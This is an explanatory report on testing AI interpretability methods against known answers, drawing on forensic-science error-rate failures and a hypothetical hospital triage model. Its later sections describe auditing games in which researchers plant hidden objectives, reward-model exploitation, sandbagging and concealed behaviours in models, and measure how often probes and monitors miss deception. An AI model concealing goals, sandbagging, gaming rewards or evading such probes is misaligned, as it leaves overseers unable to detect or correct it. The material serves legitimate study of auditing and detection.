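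It is usually impossible to tell from the result whether this has happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing when the models processed the test sentences normally, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

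In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she". The researchers ran an automated search for the pattern of activations that controlled this choice. When the planted pathways pushed individual units of the model outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes came mainly through those pathways. A researcher who did not know about the pathways would have thought the search had found how the model tracks gender.

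Two common checks measure how unusual the altered activations are, but both did worse than guessing on the gender task. Liu and Chen's check reruns the intervention while holding later units within the range they show on ordinary inputs, and measures how much of the effect disappears. When the hidden pathway pushed units out of range, the check rated a misleading success as more suspicious than a genuine one at least 82% of the time. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the figure in the three larger models was between 39% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Refinements helped in some models but not in others.

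Researchers disagree about how often this happens in unmodified models. Makelov and colleagues constructed an early example, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common such cases are in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task when the search had to avoid the places where the real mechanism was most likely to be. The triage regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a successful intervention is misleading, but she can ask whether the effect persists when the rest of the model stays within its normal range.

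### Several accounts that fit the same data

Even a well-run experiment may not determine which explanation is right, because several incompatible explanations can fit the data equally well. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Méloux and colleagues give an example that also applies to the triage model. Suppose two of the model's components, A and B, each become active when a patient is uninsured, and the model lowers the score if either is active.

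One team disables component B, finds that the model still lowers the scores of uninsured patients, and reports that component A is responsible. Another team disables A, gets the same result, and reports that B is responsible. Each account names a single component and reproduces the model's scores perfectly, so readers can't choose between them on accuracy or simplicity.

Researchers can settle this with a different experiment, in which they take the record of an insured patient, for whom both components are inactive, and activate only A. The score falls, although the account that names only B predicts no change. Activating only B refutes the account that names only A in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both. Before anyone has run these tests, researchers would be correct to report that either component is enough to lower the score. The right experiments were obvious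 in this example, but finding them in a large model, where a backup pathway may operate only on certain inputs, is an unsolved problem.

The two contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues describe were a real dispute of this kind, about networks that learn group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a pack of cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that networks do this by turning each shuffle into a grid of numbers, called a matrix, and multiplying the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks sort the shuffles into families and work out the answer from those. Wu and colleagues (2025) then united the two accounts in one framework.

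These networks were small and had one precisely defined mathematical task, yet it still took a third study to reconcile the accounts. A triage model allows many more rival explanations. The regulator can ask the developer to name the most plausible rival to its account, describe an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results, and report what happened when staff tried it.

### A randomised control for the triage model

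Suppose a patients' group doubts the developer's claim and hires its own researchers. They train a probe on the triage model's activations, using records from equal numbers of insured and uninsured patients. The probe identifies insurance status with 81% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, so the group announces that the model has learned to recognise uninsured patients and puts the effect at 31 percentage points.

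The regulator asks for a randomised control. The researchers make 20 copies of the model, replace the weights in each with random numbers, and train a new probe on every copy with the same records. These probes average 68%, and none reaches 81%. Entries such as "free clinic" or the patient's age reveal a lot about insurance, and they affect the activations even when the model has learned nothing. Training therefore accounts for 81 − 68 = 13 points, and the other 18 come from the records and the probe.

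Could the remaining 13 points be luck? If training made no difference, the real model would be just one more copy, and its chance of coming first out of 21 would be 1 in 21. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if training had added nothing. Méloux and colleagues give the general formula:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of randomised copies and k is the number that do at least as well as the real model. Here B is 20 and k is 0, so p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is the lowest possible value with 20 copies. If one copy had reached 81%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

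The problem with the salmon can also arise here. If the researchers had tried a probe on each of 30 layers and reported only the best, luck alone would produce a p-value of 0.048 at one or two layers on average, since 30/21 is about 1.4. A simple and strict correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0017. The p-value cannot be that low with fewer than 599 copies. The regulator should therefore ask how many layers and probes the researchers tried, as well as how many copies they made.

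Even a perfect result on this test would not show whether the triage model uses insurance status. Training may have made the model better at tracking age, from which a probe could infer who has Medicare. It may also have preserved information about insurance that the model never uses, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense in their models. Random copies cannot distinguish these possibilities from real use, because they show only what a probe can read from an untrained model.

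An intervention could test whether the model's scores depend on the pattern that the probe reads. Suppose the researchers take 500 pairs of records that differ only in whether the patient is insured, and find that insured patients score 6 points higher on average. They then copy the pattern from each insured run into the matching uninsured run. This raises the uninsured scores by 4.5 points on average, for a patching score of 4.5/6, or 0.75, while copying random patterns of the same size raises them by only 0.3 points. That would be good evidence that the model's scores can depend on this pattern. The evidence would be stronger if the effect persisted when later layers stayed within their normal range.

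The 6-point gap alone would show that insurance affects the score. The intervention is more useful when the record has no insurance entry to change and the model may be inferring the patient's insurance status from an address or an employer. Researchers can then alter the internal pattern directly and leave the record unchanged. If the score doesn't change, that is some evidence that the model doesn't use the pattern, though a backup pathway could produce the same result.

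### What it means to pass

The trained BERT's sentiment probes comfortably beat guessing but still failed the comparison with random networks, which some researchers call an easy test that any good study passes. Méloux and colleagues agree that it is easy, and treat it only as a first step towards testing explanations against serious rivals. The model does not need retraining for this check, and some versions require only a single run. A developer would therefore have difficulty justifying leaving it out.

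A better objection to the comparison with the salmon is that a random network carries information about its input, whereas the fish had no thoughts about the photographs. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder might be describing this information correctly. If so, "the activations reveal insurance status" is true of the random copies as well, and the mistake is to present it as something the model learned or as part of how the model reaches its score.

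Another reply is that an explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. Engineers can predict when a behaviour will occur, or change it, without knowing every pathway behind it. Suppose the triage developer finds a pattern whose removal closes the gap between insured and uninsured patients on 10,000 new pairs of records. The regulator could give this result a lot of weight without accepting the developer's account of why it works. Grant and colleagues similarly think that a large enough set of intervention tests will suffice for many practical projects. Méloux and colleagues accept usefulness as a goal, but warn that testing for it also requires a control. Removing a random pattern might also close the gap, for instance by making all the scores more alike, which would make the model worse at recognising urgent cases.

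Some findings have survived. Méloux and colleagues ran the same test on three claims about what activations reveal, each time with 100 randomised copies.

| Claim | What the copies kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's activations reveal the sentiment of film reviews | Nothing learned | No layer did reliably better than the copies |
| BERT's activations reveal whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech | Nothing learned | Only the middle layers did better, and by much less than a comparison with guessing suggests |
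| The activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, reveal the latitude and longitude of places it reads about | The trained numbers for each word | The final layers did better |

In the third test, the numbers representing individual words accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' locations before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. A large part of the model's map was therefore present before its layers did any processing.

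Sparse autoencoders have also distinguished trained networks from random ones in some settings. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones, and another study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that components grew more abstract in later layers only in the trained models. These successes depended on the model, the data and the measure, so the triage developer cannot cite them instead of running a control on its own model.

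## Asking for a measured error rate, and what forensic science did without one

A randomised control can show that a finding has nothing to do with what a model learned, but it doesn't show how often the method gives the wrong answer. To measure that, someone has to test the method on many cases with known answers and count the mistakes. For decades, courts admitted some forensic methods without such measurements. The practitioners of those methods had training courses, professional associations and long experience.

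### Hair comparison at the FBI

A hair examiner uses a microscope to compare more than 20 features of a hair from a crime scene with those of about 50 hairs from a suspect. If the features agree, the examiner calls the hairs "consistent", meaning that the suspect could be the source. How strongly this counts against the suspect depends on how many other people's hair would also look consistent. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues explain in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (2023) that nobody knew how many would. Two former heads of the FBI's hair unit later said that their training had not prepared them to answer this question for jurors.

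By 1985 even senior FBI examiners accepted that a hair could not identify one person, but many examiners kept implying in court that it could. Over 25 years the FBI also taught two-week courses to several hundred state and local examiners. Until 2012 the bureau had no written standards for how its hair examiners should explain their results in court, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

The exoneration of Donald Gates in 2009 drew attention to the problem. At his 1982 trial, an FBI examiner had testified that Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department began reviewing old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

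The FBI announced the first results in April 2015. Reviewers had read 268 trial transcripts in which an FBI examiner's hair evidence counted against the defendant, and found erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* reports that 26 of the 28 examiners involved had given flawed testimony and that the trials included 32 death-penalty cases. By 2018, reviewers had found erroneous statements in 450 of 484 transcripts, or 93%.

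The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. An examiner might say or imply that the hair came from the defendant and nobody else, give a probability that no data supported, or cite the thousands of hairs he had compared over his career as proof that a mistaken match was very unlikely.

The 96% figure describes what examiners said about their results, not how many of their matches were wrong. Cole and colleagues stress that it is compatible with any false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. A 2002 FBI study provides better evidence on the matches themselves, because it used DNA to re-examine hairs from earlier cases. It found that 9 of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had called indistinguishable, or about 11%, came from different people, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from his council of science advisers (PCAST).

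Even this figure is the share of matches that were wrong, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of pairs of hairs from different people that examiners wrongly match. If the examiners had compared only 20 pairs from different people and matched 9 of them, the false-positive rate would be 45%. If they had compared 900 such pairs and matched 9, it would be 1%. In both cases 9 of the 80 matches could be wrong, so an overseer who hears that "11% were wrong" should ask whether that means 11% of the matches or 11% of the pairs from different people.

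Cole and colleagues report that reviewers of hair comparison evidence found errors in 93% of the trial transcripts but in only about half of 1,729 written laboratory reports. Testimony is longer than a report, so it leaves more room for mistakes, but Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. The triage regulator could therefore compare what the developer's staff tell her in a meeting with what they put in writing.

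Some examiners met the FBI's standard by saying only that hairs were "similar" or "consistent". In cases where courts later cleared the defendant, this cautious testimony had contributed to more convictions than erroneous testimony had. Exoneration cases can't show how often hair evidence helped to convict guilty people, but they suggest that careful wording isn't enough when nobody has measured the method's error rate. A developer might write that its results are "consistent with" a model that ignores insurance status. The regulator would still need to know how often a model that uses insurance status gives the same results.

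### Bullet lead and bite marks

The FBI also used to compare the chemical composition of lead in bullets from crime scenes with that of bullets in a suspect's possession. If the compositions matched, an examiner could connect the two. But even a perfect chemical measurement does not show how many other bullets have the same composition. In 2004 the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, reviewed the method at the FBI's request. It found too little research to support a definite connection between two bullets. PCAST later gave bullet-lead analysis as an example of a method that could not be fixed.

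Bite-mark analysis assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences reliably. The examiner decides whether an injury is a bite, then compares it with a suspect's teeth. PCAST found only a few studies of whether examiners could do this, none of them properly designed. False-positive rates were typically above 10%, and the design of several studies probably made the rates look lower than they were. Examiners did not consistently agree on which injuries were human bites. PCAST thought the method had little prospect of becoming valid, so it advised against spending much money on developing it.

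### What the National Academies and PCAST concluded

In 2009 the National Research Council published a broad review of forensic science. Its main conclusion was that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific source consistently and with a high degree of certainty (quoted in Swofford and Champod, 2022, *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*). Fingerprint, firearms and hair examiners had all been making such links in court.

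DNA analysis earned its standing partly because a court rejected it. In the late 1980s people called it infallible, although laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding when two DNA patterns matched. A New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989, and forensic scientists and scientists from other fields then worked together to develop reliable methods. Excluding a promising method can therefore lead to a better one, if its developers respond by testing it.

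In 2016, PCAST set out what such testing should establish, and distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. Foundational validity requires studies showing that a method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means that the same examiner reaches the same answer on a second attempt, and reproducible means that different examiners reach the same answer. A method can be repeatable and reproducible without being accurate, because examiners can all make the same mistake every time.

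How to test a method depends on how much judgement it needs. If a laboratory follows precise written steps, as in the analysis of one person's DNA, scientists can check each step separately. If the result depends on an examiner's judgement, PCAST wants a "black-box" study, in which many examiners judge many samples and researchers count the errors without studying how the examiners reasoned. PCAST also requires studies by more than one group.

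Validity as applied requires the examiner to have shown in tests that she can use the method accurately, and to keep notes that let others check how she used it this time. She must also report the error rates from the studies and show that their samples resemble the evidence in the case. For the triage model, evidence that a probe works well on other companies' models would bear on foundational validity. Validity as applied would depend partly on whether staff trained the probe on suitable patient records and whether the triage model resembles the models in the studies.

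PCAST found fingerprint analysis foundationally valid although it relies on judgement, but with error rates far higher than its practitioners had claimed. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to one error in 11 million cases. In an FBI study published in 2011, examiners wrongly matched 6 of 3,628 pairs of prints from different people, or about 1 in 604. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false matches in 995 definite answers, or about 1 in 24.

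In the Miami-Dade study, 35 of the 42 false matches looked like clerical errors. Without them, the rate would have been about 0.7% rather than 4.2%, but PCAST counted them anyway because researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results. A clerical error in a real case could also send someone to prison. If the triage developer reports an error rate, the regulator could ask whether staff excluded any failures and, if so, when they decided to.

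PCAST also recommends reporting the highest rate that the data plausibly allow, which is 1 in 306 for the FBI study and 1 in 18 for the Miami-Dade study. This matters most when a study is small. In one pilot study, examiners gave only 15 definite answers about prints from different people. The only false match appeared to be a clerical error, but even with it excluded, the true rate could have been as high as 19%.

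### Why practitioners' confidence was no guide

In 2008 a firearms examiner told Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, that his method had an error rate of zero. When Rakoff asked how that could be, the examiner replied that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted" (Skene, 2018, *Up to the courts*). But juries had convicted those defendants partly because of his testimony, so the convictions could not show whether it was right. A developer makes the same mistake if it argues that its analysis must be sound because other regulators have accepted it.

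Other examiners were less certain but seldom had better evidence. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) describes a survey in which Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners from various disciplines about error rates. For methods that compare patterns, such as fingerprints, answers ranged from "impossible" to one false positive in every two cases. When asked for a source, 79% could not cite one, and only 12 could name a specific article or study.

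Scurich and colleagues then surveyed 79 firearms examiners. More than a third gave no estimate of their field's false-positive rate. The others most often answered 1%, and their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%. The participants had volunteered through their professional association's online forum, so they may have known the research better than most examiners.

Long experience improves judgement when people find out which of their judgements were wrong. A hair examiner who declared a match seldom found out, because before DNA testing there was usually no independent way to check. After 20 years he could honestly say that he knew of no mistakes. The same applies to an interpretability researcher who has labelled thousands of components without ever learning which labels were wrong. John Butler, a forensic scientist at the US standards agency NIST, put the matter as a question that needs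 no technical training: "Do you have data to support your claims?" (Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016) quotes him.)

Many practitioners objected to PCAST's insistence on such data. Skene reports their complaints that the council included no active forensic scientists, that its criteria for a good study were arbitrary and rigid, and that training and professional experience can be enough to show that a method is reliable. The first complaint has some force, since outsiders may misunderstand how examiners work. But they can still design a black-box study, because they only need to know which answers are right.

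### The 2023 firearms test

A gun's barrel leaves fine marks on the bullets it fires. Firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope to decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet. They answer "identification" if they think it did, "elimination" if they think it did not, or "inconclusive" if they can't tell.

Many examiners take regular tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a commercial company. In 2023 CTS sent them bullets from a known gun and four other bullets, and asked whether the known gun had fired any of the four. The known gun had fired none of them. One of the four came from a different type of gun, and 275 examiners correctly eliminated it. The other three came from another gun that was harder to tell apart from the known gun.

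Scurich and Albright (2026) analysed the results in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. The 280 examiners gave 840 answers on the three hard bullets: 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusives. The error rate depends on how one treats the inconclusives.

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as an answer, but not as an error | 161 / 840 | 19.2% |
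| Leave it out, so that only definite answers count | 161 / 433 | 37.2% |
| Count it as an error | (161 + 407) / 840 | 67.6% |

These figures come from one pair of guns, and the answers were not independent. About 22% of the examiners, roughly 62 people, made at least one false identification, and they averaged between two and three each. Someone who mistook one bullet from the second gun probably mistook the others for the same reason. The test shows that trained examiners can fail badly on a hard comparison, but not how often they face such comparisons at work.

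A committee of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the main professional body, investigated and concluded in November 2024 that nobody had swapped the samples and that the examiners had made errors. It spoke to several of them and found three recurring causes. Some had let expectations or irrelevant information influence them, for example by assuming that at least one bullet had to match. Others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and guessed; one thought the laboratory no longer allowed such answers. The rest had treated a lack of clear differences between two bullets as enough similarity for a match.

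The committee recommended better tests and clearer training. Scurich and Albright praise the committee for investigating but argue that it focused on individual failures and paid too little attention to the test and the wider discipline. For instance, the expectation of a match also arises in casework, where police sometimes send bullets to a laboratory with a form asking the examiner to match them to a particular gun.

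### Why earlier tests reported 1% or less

CTS firearms tests had usually shown error rates of 1% or less, and examiners cited these results in court as evidence of their skill. One reason for the low rates is that the tests were easy. CTS's president had acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier, and the tests routinely included bullets from a different type of gun, which examiners can rule out by features such as calibre. If a test mixed one comparison as hard as those of 2023 with 19 easy ones that nobody got wrong, a 19.2% error rate on the hard one would average out to about 1% overall.

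CTS itself says that its tests do not establish error rates for the profession. They serve other purposes, such as finding examiners who lack basic competence, and an easy test may be good enough for that. It is a mistake to use the results to estimate how often examiners are wrong in real cases.

Larger studies intended to measure accuracy had a different problem. In a "closed-set" study, examiners receive bullets from, say, ten guns and have to say which gun fired each one. The right gun is always among the ten, so an examiner can score well by choosing the gun whose marks look closest. In a real case, the right gun may not be among those tested, and then the closest match is wrong. PCAST compared three study designs.

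| Design | Inconclusive answers | False positives among definite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set: the right gun is always present (four studies) | 0.2% | 2 in 10,207, or about 1 in 5,100 |
| Partly open: the right gun is missing for 2 of 15 samples (Miami-Dade police) | 41.8% | 4 in 192, or 1 in 48 |
| Open: each comparison is separate, and the right gun may be missing (Ames Laboratory) | 33.7% | 22 in 1,443, or about 1 in 66 |

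The false-positive rate was about 100 times higher when examiners could not rely on finding a match. Examiners in a closed-set study may also guess its design, because nearly every sample resembles one of the guns.

To make a test realistically hard, its designers have to look for cases that are likely to mislead. In the 2011 fingerprint study, FBI researchers searched a database of 58 million prints for ones that closely resembled the test prints but came from different people. Police who search the same database for a suspect face similar near misses. For the triage model, a near miss might be a model that never reads the insurance entry but infers insurance status from a patient's address. Testing a method only on models that read the entry directly would not show how well it handles this harder case.

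Participants also need to take the same test. In 2023 one laboratory bought two sets of the test bullets and found that only one had marks clear enough for a definite answer, although the same guns had fired both. Some differences between examiners' answers may therefore have come from the bullets. AI researchers can avoid this problem by giving every participant an identical copy of a model.

### Who decides the right answer, and what to do with "cannot tell"

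In the 2023 test, CTS knew which gun had fired each bullet, so the true answer for every bullet was "elimination". But it also accepted "inconclusive" as correct. Several laboratories had tried the test beforehand, and some of their examiners could not reach a definite answer. "Inconclusive" was later the most common answer on the hard bullets.

Scurich and Albright call this consensus scoring, because it judges examiners by what other examiners say. It can be useful when nobody knows the truth, as in judging figure skating, but it can't reveal a mistake that most of the profession makes. If all the bite-mark examiners in a study agreed that an injury matched a suspect's teeth, they would get perfect scores whether or not he had caused it. The same caution applies when several interpretability researchers agree on what a component means. Their agreement is evidence that the label is reproducible,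 but measuring a method's accuracy requires a test where the truth is known independently. Known-answer tests do this for AI methods.

Researchers still disagree about whether an inconclusive answer can be an error. Some say it never can, because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. An examiner who admits that she can't tell is better than one who guesses, and penalising her would encourage guessing. Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer can be an error, for instance when the marks are clear enough for a definite one. Without some penalty, an examiner could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" to every hard question.

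Part of the disagreement arises because people need different rates for different purposes. A juror who hears an examiner declare a match needs the error rate among definite answers, which is why PCAST concentrates on it. A police chief deciding whether to pay for firearms examination also needs to know how often it produces no answer. The safest course is to publish all the counts, as in the 2023 test, so that readers can calculate the rate they need. Scurich and Albright would also have examiners state their confidence in every judgement, which would show how accuracy varies with confidence.

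The issue matters even more when the claim is that a model doesn't use something. Suppose the triage developer's method can answer "uses insurance status", "does not use it" or "cannot tell", and staff summarise the last two as "found no sign". On 20 models that do use insurance status, the method correctly flags 12, wrongly clears 2 and can't tell for 6. The developer could leave out the 6 and report a miss rate of 2 in 14, or about 14%. But the regulator would hear "found no sign" for 8 of the 20 models, a miss rate of 40%. She should ask what the method reports when it can't tell, and count those cases according to what she would do with that report.

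### Checking without knowing the first answer

One examiner who made a false identification in 2023 said that a qualified colleague had checked his work and agreed. The colleague already knew his conclusion when checking it. Scurich and Albright argue that such a check is worse than none, because it gives the impression that two people reached the same answer independently. In a Rhode Island case that came to light in 2024, three examiners reported a match between items that could not have matched because they came from different types of gun.

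Scurich and Albright found only one study of how much this matters in firearms work. Mattijssen and colleagues compared checks in real cases at a European laboratory, and found that the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed checkers disagreed in 5% of cases, blind checkers would disagree in about 21%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study shows that informed checkers agree partly because they know the first examiner's conclusion, but it can't show that blind checkers were more often right, since nobody knew the true answers in these cases. In Scurich and colleagues' survey, about 95% of firearms examiners said the colleagues who checked their work rarely or never disagreed with them.

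Even when the first examiner's answer is hidden, the second examiner can infer that it was a match if the laboratory sends only matches for checking. PCAST therefore recommends sending a mix of matches, eliminations and inconclusive results. It also recommends that fingerprint examiners write down the features they see in a crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. FBI scientists had found that examiners often changed the features they had marked once they saw a print that seemed to match. A researcher could similarly write down what she thinks a model component does before learning which answer her employer hopes for.

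Even a blind check may reduce errors less than one would expect, because the same comparison can mislead both examiners. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that the chance of two examiners making the same mistake is the product of their individual error rates, which is true only if their errors are unrelated. In that case, if each is wrong in 1 case in 66, both would be wrong in 1 in 4,356. But if 1 comparison in 66 is so misleading that every examiner gets it wrong, a second examiner would catch none of the errors. The real figure probably lies between these two, and PCAST says that only a test of the whole checking procedure can establish it. Two research teams that use the same sparse autoencoder to examine a model may likewise both miss whatever it fails to capture.

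### How much low error rates prove

Defenders of firearms examination point to several large validation studies that report false-positive rates below 1%. In the Ames study, examiners falsely matched only 22 of 2,178 pairs from different guns, which would be very unlikely if the marks carried no useful information. Training can also make a measurable difference. In an Australian fingerprint experiment, 37 experts made 3 false matches in 444 comparisons of similar prints from different people, and did much better than 37 novices.

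Scurich and Albright reply that independent analysts have found serious problems in the data from the large firearms studies and in the conclusions drawn from them. They also argue that an error rate depends on how hard the comparisons are, and that nobody has shown that test comparisons are as hard as those in real cases. The same problem applies to the 2023 test, whose three difficult bullets may have been harder to compare than most evidence. So neither 1% nor 19.2% is a reliable estimate of how often examiners wrongly identify a gun in criminal cases.

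The defenders' studies do support the narrower claim that examiners make few false identifications on materials like those tested, when they may answer "inconclusive" if unsure. A court could use that claim if someone also showed that the bullets in the case resembled those materials. As part of validity as applied, PCAST asked examiners in 2016 to show this resemblance, state the measured error rate, and claim no greater accuracy.

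The triage regulator can read a developer's error rate in the same way. A 5% miss rate on small models that staff trained to read an insurance entry would be useful, but it would support the developer's claim about the hospital's much larger model only if there were also evidence that the method works as well on models of that size and on models that infer insurance status indirectly.

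## Testing the method on models whose answer is known

Researchers can test a firearms examiner because somebody knows which gun fired each bullet. Nobody knows whether the hospital's triage model uses insurance status, but researchers can build other models that they know do or don't use it, and check whether the developer's method gives the right answer for those.

The developer could train 40 smaller versions of its model. For 20 of them, staff would change the training records so that uninsured patients get lower scores than insured patients with the same symptoms. The other 20 would learn from records in which insurance makes no difference. Staff would then test every model on pairs of records that differ only in insurance, to confirm that it affects the scores of only the first 20. Someone outside the team would replace the models' names with random codes and pass the models to analysts,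 who would use the method to judge whether insurance affects each model's scores. They would write down their answers before anyone revealed the key. Their answers for the first 20 models would give the method's miss rate, and those for the other 20 would give its false-positive rate. Researchers call models with planted properties "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

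The analysts must not be able to find the answer in ways that a real case would not allow. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes several precautions against this. An AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, looked for flaws that the researchers had planted in medical prediction models, and it could only send inputs to a model and read the predictions. The researchers checked beforehand that flawed and clean models answered every request in the same form, and they removed details from error messages that might have revealed the flaw. They also logged every request, and a program counted any attempts to look inside the tool instead of querying the model.

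### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a property in a model and other teams try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known example in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this aim.

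Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one successful technique was to inspect which components of a sparse autoencoder were active. Another was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can bring out knowledge a model has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant.

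The game showed that outsiders can uncover a hidden aim. It did not show how much looking inside the model helped, because the successful teams also had the model's training data. It also tested only one model, so it could not give an error rate. Researchers have since built larger sets of models with planted behaviors.

The newest study is also the closest to the triage case. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in a language model that answered medical exam questions. Some versions favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some gave Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers from a model, questioned the model, and could also use one of three tools for inspecting its internals.

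Across 163 models, the auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools helped with race, but one of them made the auditor less successful with age. A developer that has tested its method on racial bias therefore can't assume that the method would detect the use of insurance status equally well. Even without internal tools, the auditor did well on models that mentioned the bias when they wrote out their reasoning.

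*AuditBench* consists of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from revealing it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The table gives the investigator's success rate with chat alone and with various extra tools.

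| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that writes openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper AI that chooses the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which adds a pattern linked with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

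The three best tools only changed how the investigator prompted the model. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering did harm because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator could receive the right evidence and still fail to draw the right conclusion. One tool listed components related to the format of programming contests, which pointed to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

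Every model investigated in these three projects had something to find, so the results don't measure false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included clean models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* for this reason. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of them odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

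After 160 hours of work, the investigating team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and accused all three clean models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, fewer than the two and a half that guessing would average. Probes pointed to one real sandbagger, but the harmless habits also set them off. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, including five from a trial game, are too few to give error rates. Still, the outcome suggests that a triage developer's test should include clean models with other peculiarities, such as lower scores for patients who arrive at night.

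### Probes for deception

Some developers would like to ask a model about its aims and use a probe to check whether the answer is a lie. Researchers usually grade such probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues published the newest results in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts and tested them on eight language models that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. On five of the eight models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997.

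A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. In a different test, in which AI agents secretly worked on a task the user had not requested, the best probe did clearly better than an AI monitor that read the transcript. On one large model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the offending steps.

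A probe with a high AUROC can still have a high miss rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements by AI agents. With its threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral exchanges, the probe missed 43.2% of the deceptive cases, and at 1% it missed 81.1%. A regulator who receives an AUROC should ask for the miss rate at the threshold the developer actually used.

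Results also depend heavily on how the models came to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50. The detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when instructions told models to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training. An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

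Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same kinds of planted model and got much better results using more training data and more complex probes. The two studies show that one probe's results are weak evidence of how well another will work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly found that probes could do much better when researchers matched them to a particular type of deception.

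Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier probe whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Once this was corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

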